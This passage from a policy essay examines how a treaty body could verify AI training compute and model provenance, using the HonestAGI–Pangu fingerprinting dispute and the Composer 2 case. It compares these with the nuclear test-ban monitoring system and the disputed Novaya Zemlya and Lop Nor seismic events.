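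These results make the 0.927 much weaker evidence of copying. Even if every copied model scored at least that high, such a score would multiply the odds of copying by only about 27/5, or 5.4. Someone who had put the chance of copying at 10% should then raise it to about 38%. The calculation is rough because the 27 pairs come from only eight models. The resemblance in the feed-forward layers should add some evidence, but HonestAGI compared it with only one other pair.

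The table does not clear Huawei. The derived models in the third row had mostly undergone fairly light further training, while Pangu would have undergone trillions of tokens of it, which could pull a copy's score well below 0.997. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the measure on 60 derived models and 90 unrelated pairs. With the cut-off set to allow at most 1% false alarms, the measure caught 75% of the derived models, including eight of the ten upcycled models but only three of the ten that had undergone long continued training. According to HonestAGI, Pangu had undergone both upcycling and long continued training.

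Both groups were promoting their own methods, so they had some reason to make a competing one look bad. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, also had a rival method, yet they reported 99.6% accuracy for HonestAGI's measure on a standard benchmark. They noted, however, that the benchmark lacks certain kinds of altered models, including enlarged ones, and HonestAGI said Pangu was an enlarged model. How reliable the measure appears depends largely on who picks the test models.

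The result also depends on the method. Wang and colleagues used several published techniques to compare Llama 2 with an unrelated Qwen model. One, based on the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, scored the pair at 0.997 out of 1. Another, which compares the models' internal responses to the same text, scored the pair at 0.251.

### How the matter ended

The dispute never reached a formal conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, HonestAGI's GitHub page soon disappeared, but an archived copy survived. Commenters on the Chinese forum Zhihu argued that standard deviations were not enough to establish copying. Alibaba, the supposed victim, had not commented when zhangxinyue wrote on 7 July. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models of unclear origin in a version of their paper from early 2026.

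Researchers did develop better tools for the question. Zeng and colleagues' method separated all 60 derived models from the 90 unrelated pairs, even though the developer of one derived model had trained it on 5.5 trillion more tokens. The method takes about 30 seconds on a single graphics card. Zhang and Goldstein's method estimates how likely two models would be to match as closely as they do if they had started from separate random points.

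Pangu splits text into tokens differently from Qwen, so Zhang and Goldstein also tested whether their method still works after such a change. They discarded a small Qwen model's embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) and retrained the model with a different way of splitting text. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, they found no significant link to the original. After 3.3 billion, the probability of a chance match was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. Changing how a copied model splits text would therefore be a poor way to hide the copying if the model had gone through trillions of tokens of further training.

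In July 2026, Bin Adil and Aamir still used HonestAGI's original range of 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models as a reference point for their own tool. The tool combines several fingerprints, which gives it some protection, but an international body that adopted published software without retesting it could easily inherit a mistake of this kind.

### Composer 2: a name in a response

In March 2026, a much simpler clue revealed the origin of Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor. A response from an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, contained an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2.5, confirmed that Cursor had built on it.

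The identifier was close to an admission, and Kimi K2.5's developer, which was best placed to recognise its own model, backed this up. Nobody needed to fingerprint the model or calculate an error rate. The discovery would have mattered a great deal for an agreement on training compute, because an inspector who counted only Cursor's own training would have missed the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, which was probably about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

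The developer of the earlier model often knows things that outsiders don't, especially which obscure material it used in training. Llama3-V, whose creators presented it as their own work, turned out to derive from a Chinese model called MiniCPM. Zhang and Goldstein describe how investigators questioned Llama3-V about rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Such a test works because few other models would have learned the answers.

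But developers have their own interests. Being named as the basis of a popular American product is good publicity for Moonshot. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons to say nothing about Huawei, so its silence is weak evidence either way. A state that wanted to hide a model's origin would remove the identifier, which takes only a moment. An inspectorate should look for clues like this one because they can expose careless developers, but their absence proves very little.

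### Estimating compute from outside

Some outsiders do this kind of work continuously. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, has compared the benchmark scores that developers report with its own results. For each developer, it took the best model that it had tested itself on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch's scores had a standard error of about 2 to 3 percentage points, so at the 5% significance level it chose, a developer's figure would have to differ by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as a discrepancy. Even if ten developers all reported accurately, this comparison would have about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of them.

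Epoch AI also publishes estimates of training compute. Where a developer discloses the number of parameters and tokens, the group can multiply them by six, as in the Kimi K2 calculation. Where it doesn't, the estimate may have to come from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the run uses about 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over a limit of 10²⁴. At 35%, it uses about 0.91 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the limit. An outsider would usually have to guess the percentage, and often the number of chips too.

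Epoch AI's database labels its figures confident, likely or speculative, which correspond to 90% intervals of about a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction. Even the narrowest interval is wide for enforcement. Kimi K2's training compute was about three times a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, if Moonshot's token count is right. With a threefold margin, an estimate of that size would range from about 1 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its lower end would be at about the limit. The estimates are more useful for finding runs that went far over a limit, or for catching a developer's declaration that is ten times too low.

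Outside estimates can also improve quickly once a developer publishes more. An early estimate of Kimi K3's active parameters, for example, roughly doubled after Moonshot released its technical report. But that correction is only as reliable as Moonshot's own account. Under a treaty, the developers whose figures most needed correcting would have the least reason to provide accurate ones.

### What can be said against outsiders, and for them

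HonestAGI's anonymity bothered many readers. The paper lists six names and a group e-mail address but no institution, while zhangxinyue describes a single unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Anonymity doesn't affect the arithmetic, since anyone can recompute 0.927 from public files, and it can protect an employee who would lose a job for speaking up. But it hides other relevant facts, such as whether the authors worked for a competitor or how many other comparisons they tried and left out. A treaty body could solve much of this by requiring analysts to identify themselves to its staff, who would keep the names confidential.

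Funding raises a similar worry. Yoon and colleagues declared no outside funding and no competing interests, but nobody can check this because nobody can identify them. Named researchers have sponsors too. Chinese government programmes funded the work of Zeng and colleagues, who are based in Shanghai, so American officials might discount their findings, as Chinese officials might discount an American agency's. Yet Chen and colleagues at Michigan State University found the same weakness in HonestAGI's measure. Researchers in rival countries thus reached the same conclusion from public weights, which is a kind of evidence a single intelligence service cannot provide.

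The lack of access to unreleased models is much harder to overcome. Outsiders could examine Pangu because Huawei had published its weights, but they can't do the same for a company that publishes nothing. A treaty that relied heavily on independent analysts would therefore discourage developers from publishing weights. Analysts can still query a closed model through its API, but a model that a government keeps for its own use has no public API. A treaty needs inspectors with a legal right of entry, or intelligence services, to examine those models.

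HonestAGI also had no duty to hear Huawei before accusing it of plagiarism and fabrication, and its paper includes no response from the company. In HonestAGI's defense, Huawei answered within a day, and the White House gave Moonshot no hearing over K3 either. But a public exchange of statements is a poor substitute for a procedure that could require HonestAGI to explain its choice of comparison models and Huawei to produce its training records. The accusation reached the press in a day, but Chen and colleagues did not publish their results on unrelated models until thirteen months later.

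On balance, these objections are good reasons not to let outsiders decide whether a state has complied, but much weaker reasons to ignore what outsiders find. Because HonestAGI published its method, other researchers could discover that its accusation against Pangu was badly calibrated. Nobody outside the US government can similarly check Scott Bessent's claim that it had found "watermarks" on Chinese models.

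### How a treaty body could use their work

The easiest way to use outside work is to treat it as a tip. The secretariat would accept reports from anyone, including anonymous groups, and rerun the analysis with methods it had tested itself, which takes little effort when the weights are public. It should keep the tip confidential until it has finished, because most suspicions will probably be wrong and a public accusation can damage an innocent developer. HonestAGI's paper would have been a reasonable tip. So would the identifier in the Composer 2 response, provided that staff quickly sent their own requests to the model, since the person reporting it can forge a screenshot and the developer can change the identifier.

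Outside work should have to meet a higher standard to count as evidence in a compliance case. The analysts would need to submit their code, identify the exact files they examined and disclose every comparison they made. They would also need to show how often their test flags unrelated models of the same type, and how much further training a related model can undergo before the test stops recognising it. The accused developer would get time to respond, and the secretariat would repeat the calculation. HonestAGI's paper would have failed on the error rate alone. Zhang and Goldstein's method comes closer because it produces a probability, though they say they did not design it for direct accusations.

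Outsiders would probably be most valuable as a check on the secretariat's findings. If the secretariat published its method, comparison models and results, researchers in any country could look for the kind of mistake that Chen and colleagues found. The secretariat would have to allow time for this, perhaps by issuing a provisional finding and inviting challenges before members vote on it. Outsiders could fully check a finding only if the model's weights were already public. If the weights were closed, they could test the method on open models but would have to trust the secretariat's results for the closed one.

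## The nuclear test-ban data centre: shared analysis without a verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. To check compliance, the signatory states set up a worldwide network of sensors and an office in Vienna, the International Data Centre (IDC), whose staff analyse the readings. The IDC gives every member state both the data and the analysis, but each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. In the Kimi K3 case, by contrast, one government announced its conclusion but kept the evidence to itself.

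The treaty has not entered into force, so a preparatory commission of the signatory states runs the system provisionally. Both the commission and the future treaty organisation use the initials CTBTO. In July 2025 the commission had 340 staff from 92 countries, and its 2025 budget was about $139 million, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

### From a tremor to a bulletin

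The sensor network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when it is complete. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, 293 stations and 14 laboratories had passed certification, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

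The host states own and operate the stations, so a government that wanted to hide a test would control some of the instruments that might record it. Stations therefore add digital signatures and satellite time stamps to their data. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) explain in *CTBTO* that seismic stations also report whether someone has opened the vault or borehole that holds the equipment. A government could still switch a station off, but the gap in the data would be obvious and stations in other countries would keep recording.

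CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes how the IDC handles the data. Software first searches each station's readings for signals that stand out from the background noise. It then works out which signals at different stations came from the same event, which is much harder. To locate the event, it starts from a rough position, predicts when the waves should have reached each station, and adjusts the position until the predictions match the actual arrival times as closely as possible. It also calculates a margin of error.

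The IDC sends its first automatic list of events after about an hour, based on data from the main seismic stations and the hydroacoustic stations. It may then request recordings from auxiliary seismic stations, which do not transmit continuously. A second list follows at four hours, with infrasound data added, and a third at six hours. Analysts check and correct the automatic results and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin within two days of the event.

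Radioactive evidence takes longer because the wind can take days or weeks to carry it to a station. Sampling, measurement and automatic processing take at least two more days. A radioactive sample can show that an explosion was nuclear but not where it happened, so analysts use weather data to trace the air's possible paths back from the station.

Since many of the events in the bulletins are earthquakes, the IDC also applies standard screening criteria. Coyne and colleagues describe the most effective one, which compares mb, a magnitude measured from waves that travel through the Earth's interior, with Ms, a magnitude measured from waves that travel along its surface. If an explosion and an earthquake have the same mb, the explosion will have the smaller Ms, so an event with strong surface waves for its mb is probably an earthquake. Other criteria use the event's depth and whether it happened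 offshore. The bulletin scores each event on how well it meets the criteria.

The IDC screens events by setting aside those that look natural or like ordinary blasting, and it makes no accusation about the rest. An AI secretariat could similarly set aside models whose weights and behaviour fit what their developers declared. Governments would probably still treat the remaining models as suspect. But most of them could well be compliant, so the secretariat could more accurately call them "unexplained" than "violations".

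Member states can access all of this material, raw and processed. Many have a national data centre, usually an earthquake institute or a radiation agency, that can repeat the IDC's analysis. For states with less expertise, CTBTO provides training and a free software package called "NDC in a box". Since 2022 it has run a programme through which 17 states have set up or revived a national data centre. Without such help, a state with no seismologists would have to rely on a more powerful state's reading of the data.

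### Who decides what happened

The treaty's protocol, reproduced in Nuke Watch's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, provides that the IDC's products are "without prejudice to final judgements" on the nature of any event. Those judgements remain the responsibility of the member states. The IDC thus makes technical findings but leaves governments to judge compliance.

Governments may also use national technical means in line with international law, and other states may not interfere. A government can therefore compare the IDC's bulletin with its own satellite images without showing them to anyone. If it wants an inspection, it must base its request on data from the monitoring network, technical information from its own sources, or both. An informant's word alone would presumably not be enough. Copying this clause would seriously weaken an AI agreement, because whistleblowers may be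 among the best sources on secret training runs.

A state worried about an event should, whenever possible, try to clear it up before requesting an inspection. It can ask the suspected state directly, and that state then has 48 hours to reply. It can also ask the organisation's director-general for relevant information, or ask the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, to obtain an explanation. The Council has 24 hours to forward the question, the suspected state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass on the answer. All other members learn of both the question and the reply.

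A state can also request an on-site inspection straight away. The director-general must inform the suspected state within six hours and seek an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. Approval takes at least 30 votes, more than a simple majority of 26 but fewer than the 34 normally needed for matters of substance. Because only votes in favour count, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can block an inspection.

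The Council's regional make-up makes approval harder still. The treaty gives ten seats each to Africa and to North America and Western Europe, nine to Latin America and the Caribbean, eight to South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East, and seven each to Eastern Europe and to the Middle East and South Asia (CTBTO, 2023). The three largest groups have only 29 votes, too few to approve an inspection, so every inspection needs support from at least four of the six regions. This protects a state from a small bloc of rivals, but it also lets a powerful state seek allies in many regions.

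Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They can stay for 60 days, and the Council can extend this by up to 70 more. Their report gives factual findings, and inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations. The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on a draft. The Council then considers whether anyone has broken the treaty and whether the requesting state has abused its right to request an inspection. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations or suspend its right to make further requests, whereas the United States faced no comparable risk when it accused Moonshot.

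The rules on confidentiality are much stricter for inspections than for monitoring data. An inspected state may protect sensitive sites and information unrelated to the treaty, but it may not use this right to hide a violation. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. It can also ask the director-general to keep unrelated information out of the report that goes to other states. Members must keep confidential anything the organisation gives them in confidence.

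The public does not automatically receive the monitoring data either. Researchers can get selected data for free under contract, and at the end of 2025, 28 active contracts covered 60 users in 13 countries. Seismologists can also use other seismic networks, and after North Korea's tests some published their analyses before the CTBTO had briefed its members.

### North Korea's six tests

CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* reports that the network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The table gives their yields in thousands of tonnes of TNT, as estimated by Yao and colleagues and reproduced in core-man's *North Korea Nuclear Tests*.

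| Test | Yield (kilotons) | Detection | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 0.48 | More than 20 seismic stations, with about 60% of the network running | After two weeks, in Canada |
| May 2009 | 7.7 | More than 60 seismic stations, with about 75% of the network running | None listed |
| February 2013 | 13.5 | 94 seismic and two infrasound stations | After about 55 days, in Japan and Russia |
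| January 2016 | 11.4 | 27 main seismic stations in the first automatic detection | None listed |
| September 2016 | 18.0 | States briefed about eight hours later | None listed |
| September 2017 | 109 | 131 seismic stations in the reviewed bulletin | None |

The system was fast from early on. In 2009, states received the time, place, depth and magnitude of North Korea's nuclear test about 90 minutes after the explosion, according to Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test*. In 2013, they had data before North Korea announced that year's test.

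The 2006 result is the most impressive because the explosion was so small and the network so incomplete. According to Coyne and colleagues, negotiators had used a one-kiloton explosion as a yardstick for comparing possible networks. That figure is neither a legal threshold, since the treaty bans explosions of any size, nor a fixed detection limit. The network detected a smaller explosion in North Korea, but it might miss a one-kiloton test elsewhere, especially if a state tried to hide it. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, cites a 1969 study by seismologists from ten countries, who found explosions below one kiloton difficult to detect, particularly if the tester muffled the shock.

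Proving that an explosion was nuclear has been much harder than detecting it. After North Korea's largest test, in September 2017, analysts narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres and concluded that the event was consistent with a man-made explosion. But CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) explains that they could classify it as nuclear only if they found radioactivity in the air. By the following April they had found none and were unlikely to find any later, so by that standard CTBTO never confirmed that the explosion was nuclear.

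This hardly mattered, because North Korea had announced the test itself. It also announced its other five tests, so the record is strong evidence that the network can detect explosions but weak evidence that it can settle a dispute over whether one took place. The disputed events at Novaya Zemlya and Lop Nor are better evidence on that question.

CTBTO's staff sometimes went beyond the standard bulletins. In 2017 they took the unusual step of estimating the bomb's yield, at 100 to 600 kilotons (NPR 2017). The range is wide because a small error in magnitude produces a large error in yield. A common rule of thumb is that magnitude rises by about 0.75 when yield increases tenfold. CTBTO had already revised the magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1, which by this rule would multiply the estimated yield by about 2.5. Estimates of training compute have similarly wide margins. Compliance with a limit of 10²⁴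 FLOP would depend on such an estimate, whereas the test-ban treaty bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its yield.

The 2013 test shows that an international network can collect evidence that national intelligence services would struggle to get. CTBTO said it was the only organisation to detect radioactivity from the explosion. That claim is hard to check, because an intelligence service might have kept its own detection secret. But one of the two stations that detected the radioactive xenon was in Ussuriysk, Russia, where an American agency could hardly have set up its own air sampler. China also hosts stations. Governments accept instruments on their territory more readily when an international body coordinates them and every member receives the data.

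### Why nobody can order an inspection

The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, however many others do. By August 2025, 178 states had ratified, and Tonga followed in 2026, as CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) reports. But nine of the 44 are not among them, including the United States and China, which have never ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

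Until the treaty enters into force, no state can request an inspection or use the formal clarification procedure. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The CTBTO can give all three governments the same seismic data, but it cannot send inspectors to the site.

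An AI agreement could easily repeat this mistake. Negotiators would want every state with large data centres to join, and might require all of them to ratify the agreement before it took effect. Any one of those states could then delay inspections everywhere by not ratifying. Letting the agreement take effect among the states that had joined would be safer, although a government might refuse to limit its own AI training while a rival stayed outside.

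The monitoring has worked surprisingly well without a treaty in force. The commission's budgets from 1997 to 2025 totalled the equivalent of more than $3.1 billion, and around 80% of that went to verification programmes. But the signatories have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, and some equipment is wearing out. The main seismic stations delivered about 88% of their data in 2024, below the technical requirement of more than 98%. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) warns that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

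### Two decades of practice among rivals

Seismologists from rival countries started work on the system long before there was a treaty. They had good reason to distrust official figures. In 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground test to contain its radioactive products. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismic stations had detected it no more than 400 kilometres away, which made a test ban look almost impossible to verify. Other scientists objected, and the figure rose to 3,700 kilometres based on a recording from Alaska, though that signal was doubtful.

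Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva the following year. The British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which would still have left some events unidentified and in need of inspection. Soviet experts expected about 20 of these a year, and American experts about 100. The lower number suited Moscow, which wanted few inspectors on its territory.

In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created a standing Group of Scientific Experts. Console, an Italian seismologist who took part, credits the idea to two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, who had concluded that occasional meetings would not produce results. Its members included experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986. Their task was to specify a monitoring system, so they could make progress while their governments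 still disagreed about a ban.

The group at first exchanged only short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and provided full recordings only on request. In its first large trial, in 1984, it sent the summaries mainly over weather services' communication links. The second trial, in 1991, added the full recordings, which were much larger. Up to four experimental data centres, in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data from these trials. The third trial ran from 1995 to 2000 and tested a prototype of a single international centre. Experts had therefore spent years analysing the same data in rival countries before they gave the job to one centre.

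They practised mainly on natural earthquakes, which no government had a reason to hide. Open-weight models could serve the same purpose for AI. Without needing a treaty, American, Chinese and European laboratories could run the same fingerprint tests on the same models and compare results, starting with models whose ancestry is already known. Such a trial would probably have exposed the weakness in HonestAGI's test before anyone used the test to accuse Huawei.

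### What would carry over to AI

Much of the Vienna arrangement would work well for released models, and some proposals for an AI inspectorate would copy it. Every state can examine the same open-weight model, as seismic stations in many countries can record the same explosion. A secretariat could publish a bulletin on each model, listing its parameter count, the models most closely related to it and a range for its training compute. National laboratories could then repeat the analysis.

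Unreleased models are harder to analyse because outsiders do not have the weights. A nuclear test, by contrast, shakes the ground even if the state muffles the shock. Heat and power readings may reveal a large computation but not its purpose, much as the seismic evidence from 2017 revealed an explosion but could not prove that it was nuclear. The weights could supply some of the missing evidence, as xenon does for a nuclear test, but a developer can withhold them indefinitely. Unreleased models would therefore require inspections, which nobody has ever been able to use in a real case under the test-ban system.

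A secretariat also could not share unreleased weights as freely as CTBTO shares its recordings, because a rival with a copy of the weights would have the model itself, while a seismic recording gives a rival little advantage. Member states therefore could not check each other's conclusions as they can under the Vienna system.

The main advantage of leaving the verdict to governments is that the technical staff can work for all members without having to accuse any of them. But this would also be riskier for AI than for nuclear tests. Seismologists have decades of experience in telling explosions from earthquakes, while an estimate of a model's training compute may depend on whether one believes the developer's token count. Two governments could read the same AI bulletin and reach opposite conclusions, each in line with its own interests. A secretariat could reduce this problem by stating how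 likely a violation is under listed assumptions, even if it left the final decision to states.

It would also need reliable cases to calibrate its tests. CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime* explains that, under the test-ban treaty, states are to voluntarily report chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more. These reports help prevent false alarms and tune the monitoring network. AI developers could similarly let inspectors observe some ordinary training runs and then test whether forensic methods gave the right answers.

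The methods would also have to change quickly. The list of measurements that the IDC uses for screening is part of the treaty's protocol, so changing it could take about a year even if no state objected. That is about the time between Moonshot's releases of Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. An AI agreement should therefore leave its forensic methods to an operational manual, a kind of document that the test-ban secretariat can change with the Executive Council's approval.

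The inspected parties may also own the best analytical tools. The CTBTO already relies on its members for software. The United States, which has not ratified the treaty, donated the program that the IDC is adapting for its analysts, and experts from 25 national data centres tried it out. In 2025 a working group of member states also approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, as the new starting point for the analysts' review. The treaty obliges the secretariat to share its techniques with any member that asks.

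An AI secretariat would probably depend even more on outside help, since the companies that understand large models best are often the ones whose models it would have to examine. A tool from one of these companies might, intentionally or not, miss that company's own way of hiding a violation. Experts can test seismic software on decades of earthquake records, but few large AI models have a training history that outsiders have verified. The secretariat would therefore need to train some test models itself, with known ancestry and compute, and keep them secret from the companies that supplied its tools. It could afford to train small models, but a tool that worked on those might still fail on a model the size of Kimi K3.

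## Two disputed seismic events: Novaya Zemlya 1997 and Lop Nor 2020

Two tremors, both much smaller than those from North Korea's nuclear tests, showed whether shared monitoring data could settle an argument. North Korea's tests could not show this because it announced them itself. In 1997 US officials suspected Russia of a secret test in the Arctic, and in 2026 the United States accused China of carrying one out in 2020 at Lop Nor, its test site in the north-west. Both governments denied it. In each case, analysts from US agencies, analysts from the test-ban network and independent seismologists studied the same tremor. They eventually agreed that the first was not a nuclear test, but they still disagree about the second.

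### The Kara Sea tremor

Russia's nuclear test site is on Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands. A small tremor occurred nearby on 16 August 1997, when the test-ban treaty was less than a year old and a prototype of the International Data Centre was running in Arlington, Virginia. About an hour later, the prototype's software placed the event in the Kara Sea, off the islands' eastern coast, even though the most useful station, in northern Norway, was out of action. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, note that the margins of error around this position included no land.

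US intelligence reached a different conclusion. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reports that on 18 August the CIA circulated a classified alert saying that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test on the island. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain. On 27 August the government released a statement about an event "with explosive characteristics" near the test site, and newspapers reported it the next day. A spokesman for Russia's atomic energy ministry told the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (1997) that the tremor was natural and had come from the seabed.

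The suspicion had some basis. Satellite images had shown unusual activity at the site, and Russian officials said they were carrying out or preparing subcritical experiments. These use chemical explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the treaty allows them. The United States conducted two in Nevada that year. An outside panel later agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments on Novaya Zemlya in mid-August. The secret information about the site was therefore correct, but it made a coincidental seismic event look like evidence of a nuclear explosion.

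### What the open data showed

On 21 August Frode Ringdal, who directed NORSAR, Norway's seismological centre, faxed the Pentagon an analysis that put the event at least 100 kilometres from the test site. NORSAR and a Russian institute on the Kola Peninsula had located the event independently and then compared results. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues, 1997) describes the results as very consistent. It also draws on data from Finnish stations outside the treaty network.

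One of these, known as KEV, had recorded Soviet nuclear explosions at the same test site, which allowed a simple check. A tremor sends out compression waves (P waves) and slower shear waves (S waves), and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At KEV the gap was about eight seconds longer than for a nuclear explosion in 1990. Assuming typical speeds of 8 and 4.6 kilometres per second, the extra distance is:

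8 ÷ (1/4.6 − 1/8) ≈ 87 kilometres

Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, used the same kind of comparison in *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997) and placed the tremor at least 80 kilometres east of the test site. The sea there is around 400 metres deep. Richards and Kim argue that nobody could credibly have tested a weapon there without leaving other signs, such as underwater sound, radioactivity or a huge drilling operation.

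The relative strength of the waves also suggested an earthquake, though less clearly. An explosion pushes outwards and produces mainly P waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, produces stronger S waves. Richards and Kim compared KEV's records and found the weak P waves typical of an earthquake, and Los Alamos agreed. Ringdal and colleagues called the ratio inconclusive and gave no firm verdict, although they thought the location suggested an earthquake. They also found a smaller tremor from the same spot four hours later, and aftershocks are common after earthquakes. A Russian station at Amderma, south of Novaya Zemlya, had recorded this tremor too.

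Estimates of the tremor's size also differed. The prototype centre gave a magnitude of 3.9, averaged from two stations. Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, explains that such averages run too high for small events, because often only the stations that receive unusually strong signals detect them. Sykes's corrected magnitude was 3.25, which by the usual rule of thumb cuts the implied yield to about a seventh. At that magnitude, an explosion at the test site would have had a yield of about 50 tonnes of TNT, compared with the 100 to 1,000 tonnes that Pentagon officials had given the *Washington Times*.

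### Eighty days to a retraction

The US government's own specialists soon came to accept that the event was probably an earthquake. They worked at the Air Force centre that runs America's classified detection network and also receives the treaty data. Their secret study of 4 September placed the event about 130 kilometres from the site. But Nilsen (1997) reported that an anonymous White House official said the government had not reached a conclusion, and other officials were still calling the event unresolved in late September. The Pentagon also withdrew permission for the director of the prototype data centre to present the centre's basic data at a research meeting.

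The CIA's director then asked four outside experts to review the case. On 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the agency announced that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) left open whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. The panel's report was classified, but Richelson (2006) published it in *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000* after a freedom of information request.

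The CIA defended its analysts by saying they had met policymakers' short deadlines, which force them to rely on existing intelligence. That is a fair excuse for the alert of 18 August, when the analysts had little else to go on, but not for the public statement nine days later, because Ringdal's fax had been at the Pentagon for most of a week. Sykes suspects that opponents of the treaty leaked the story to make the ban look unverifiable. He supported the treaty and had no direct evidence of the motive, but defence officials did have a habit of suspicion. They had labelled at least four of the five small tremors near Novaya Zemlya since 1986 suspicious or unclear, and Sykes concludes that all five were earthquakes.

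The US government made the mistake despite the open data, but the data made the mistake hard to sustain. Britain and Norway had seen the same readings and did not suspect a test. Outside seismologists could look up the event's position online and find recordings from stations that no intelligence agency controlled.

### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes, and had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first time the United States had directly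 accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty.

China's foreign ministry replied on 11 February that the accusation was "completely groundless" and that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test again "on an equal basis" with others. The ministry urged the United States to recommit to the moratorium on testing.

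Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, released the details on 17 February. A treaty monitoring station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away, had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he would not say whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

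The CTBTO responded the same day. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes or more, and these were "far below that level". CTBTO (2026) therefore concluded that its data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence.

NORSAR, which had helped to clear Russia in 1997, published its own analysis on 19 February. It found a small signal from the Lop Nor region at the alleged time, with P waves that were strong relative to the S waves, as an explosion might produce. But it warned that an earthquake can look the same when the evidence comes mainly from one good station, and that it could not locate the source precisely. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

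### Four things Washington would have to show

China broke the ban only if the tremor was an explosion rather than an earthquake, China caused it (presumably at its test site), the explosion was nuclear, and it involved a self-sustaining chain reaction, since the treaty permits subcritical experiments. An expert quoted in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* says that nothing released about the signal establishes even the first three conditions. Seismic data cannot establish the fourth on their own. Intercepted conversations or radioactive particles collected by aircraft might, but US officials have not said whether they have any such evidence.

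*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by SWP, a German research institute that advises the government, makes the best public case for the American view. It reports a US estimate that the signal matched an ordinary explosion of 10 tonnes. If decoupling weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, as experts think possible in hard rock, the true yield was 200 to 400 tonnes. That would be unusually large for a permitted experiment, so SWP considers a nuclear test likely but accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

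This argument's weakness is that its large yield depends on assuming that China used a cavity. Without one, 10 tonnes of chemical explosive would fit the signal just as well. A small earthquake might also fit, and Sykes noted in 1997 that earthquakes are more frequent around Lop Nor than around Novaya Zemlya.

SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. A cavity collapses where the bomb went off, but the two positions that the CTBTO published are nearly 60 kilometres apart. A collapse is still possible, because with so little data the positions could easily be wrong by that much. But if they are that uncertain, they also cannot confirm SWP's claim that the tremor came from beneath the test site.

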